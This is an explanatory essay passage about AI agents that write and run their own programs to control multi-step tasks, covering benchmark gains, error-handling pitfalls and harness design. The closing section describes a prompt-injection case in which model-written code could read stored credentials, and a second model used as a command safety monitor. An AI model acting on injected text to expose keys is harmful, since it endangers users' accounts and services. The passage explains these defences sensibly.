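Increasingly, the model writes a program and ordinary code runs it. Anthropic recommends this as a way to let Claude orchestrate its own work. For example, when an agent needs one column of a large table, a conventional loop puts the whole table into the prompt. An agent that can run code can instead write a few lines that call the tool, select the column and pass it to the next tool, so that only what the program prints enters the prompt.

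Letting Opus 4.6 filter its tool results in this way raised its accuracy on *BrowseComp* from 45.3% to 61.6%, removing about 30% of its failures. Some or all of the gain may come from shorter prompts rather than better control of the steps.

OpenAI's models do the same when they have the tools for it. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one that modelled the moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Small models can work this way too. ARC Prize (2026) gave first prize in a mid-year contest to an entry from the company Tufa Labs in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python.

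This arrangement fits neither side of the dispute neatly. In the earlier notation, code controls a run when the next step is $f(s_t)$ for a fixed rule $f$. Here the model samples the rule itself before the run, from the context $c_0$ that it has at the start:

$$f \sim M(\cdot \mid c_0), \qquad \text{next step} = f(s_t).$$

While the program runs, the same state always leads to the same next step. But if the model writes a new program for every task, two runs of the same task may follow different rules. So Anthropic can say the model is in charge, and Qi and colleagues can say code executes the loop.

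Take the eight-page job again. If the model writes a loop over the list of addresses, the run can't fetch page 1 twice, lose its place or stop after page 6 by accident. Other errors move into the writing of the program. The model can leave an address off the list, misunderstand which pages the user wanted or set the wrong condition for stopping. Mistakes in handling errors are especially easy to miss:

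```
for address in addresses:
    try:
        page = fetch(address)
        summaries.append(summarise(page))
    except Exception:
        continue    # move on to the next page
```

If page 5 times out, this program fails silently, moving on and producing a report that looks complete. A model that fetched the pages one at a time would have received the error message and might have looked for another copy. The program also repeats its mistakes. If it cuts off every page after the first 1,000 words, all eight summaries may be wrong.

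Whether writing a loop is worthwhile depends on the length of the job. If the model gets each control decision right 99% of the time, the compounding formula gives it a 92% chance of making eight decisions without an error and a 37% chance of making 100. Writing a loop is better if the model is more likely to get the loop right than to make all the decisions correctly. The program for 100 pages is no longer than the program for eight, so the case for writing one gets stronger as the number of repetitions grows.

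A developer can also check a program before relying on it, by reading ten lines of code or trying them on two pages, including one that fails to load. If the program works, the developer can save it and use it for every later run. The control is then also deterministic from one run to the next, much like the Source Code Agent's blueprints, some of which people wrote with an AI agent's help.

Writing the whole program in advance works badly when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't discovered yet, as CaMeL's failure on *AgentDyn* showed. GPT-6 Astra could revise its maze programs whenever the game didn't match its predictions. The model can repair the plan with each revision, but it can also make a mistake.

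### Boundaries that stay in code

Programs written by the model are harder for a gate to control. Anthropic notes that a general command line gives the harness only a string of text, which has the same form whether the command lists files or deletes them. It therefore recommends separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that code can read the details and ask the user to confirm. An editing tool can also block writes to a file that has changed since the model last read it. So although Anthropic urges developers to remove old harness code, it would keep some fixed rules about what an agent may do.

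Anthropic has also begun to relax some of these boundaries. Claude Code has a mode in which a second Claude model reads each command and judges whether it is safe. This makes the check more flexible, but the decision is again sampled from a model, and Anthropic recommends the mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

Better models have led Anthropic to rely more on fixed boundaries to protect access credentials. In an early version of its hosted agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the passwords and keys for other services, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read them. The engineers moved the keys out of reach of any code the model writes. Anthropic explains that only limiting what each key allowed would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much harm with a limited key, an assumption that becomes less safe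 as the model gets more capable.
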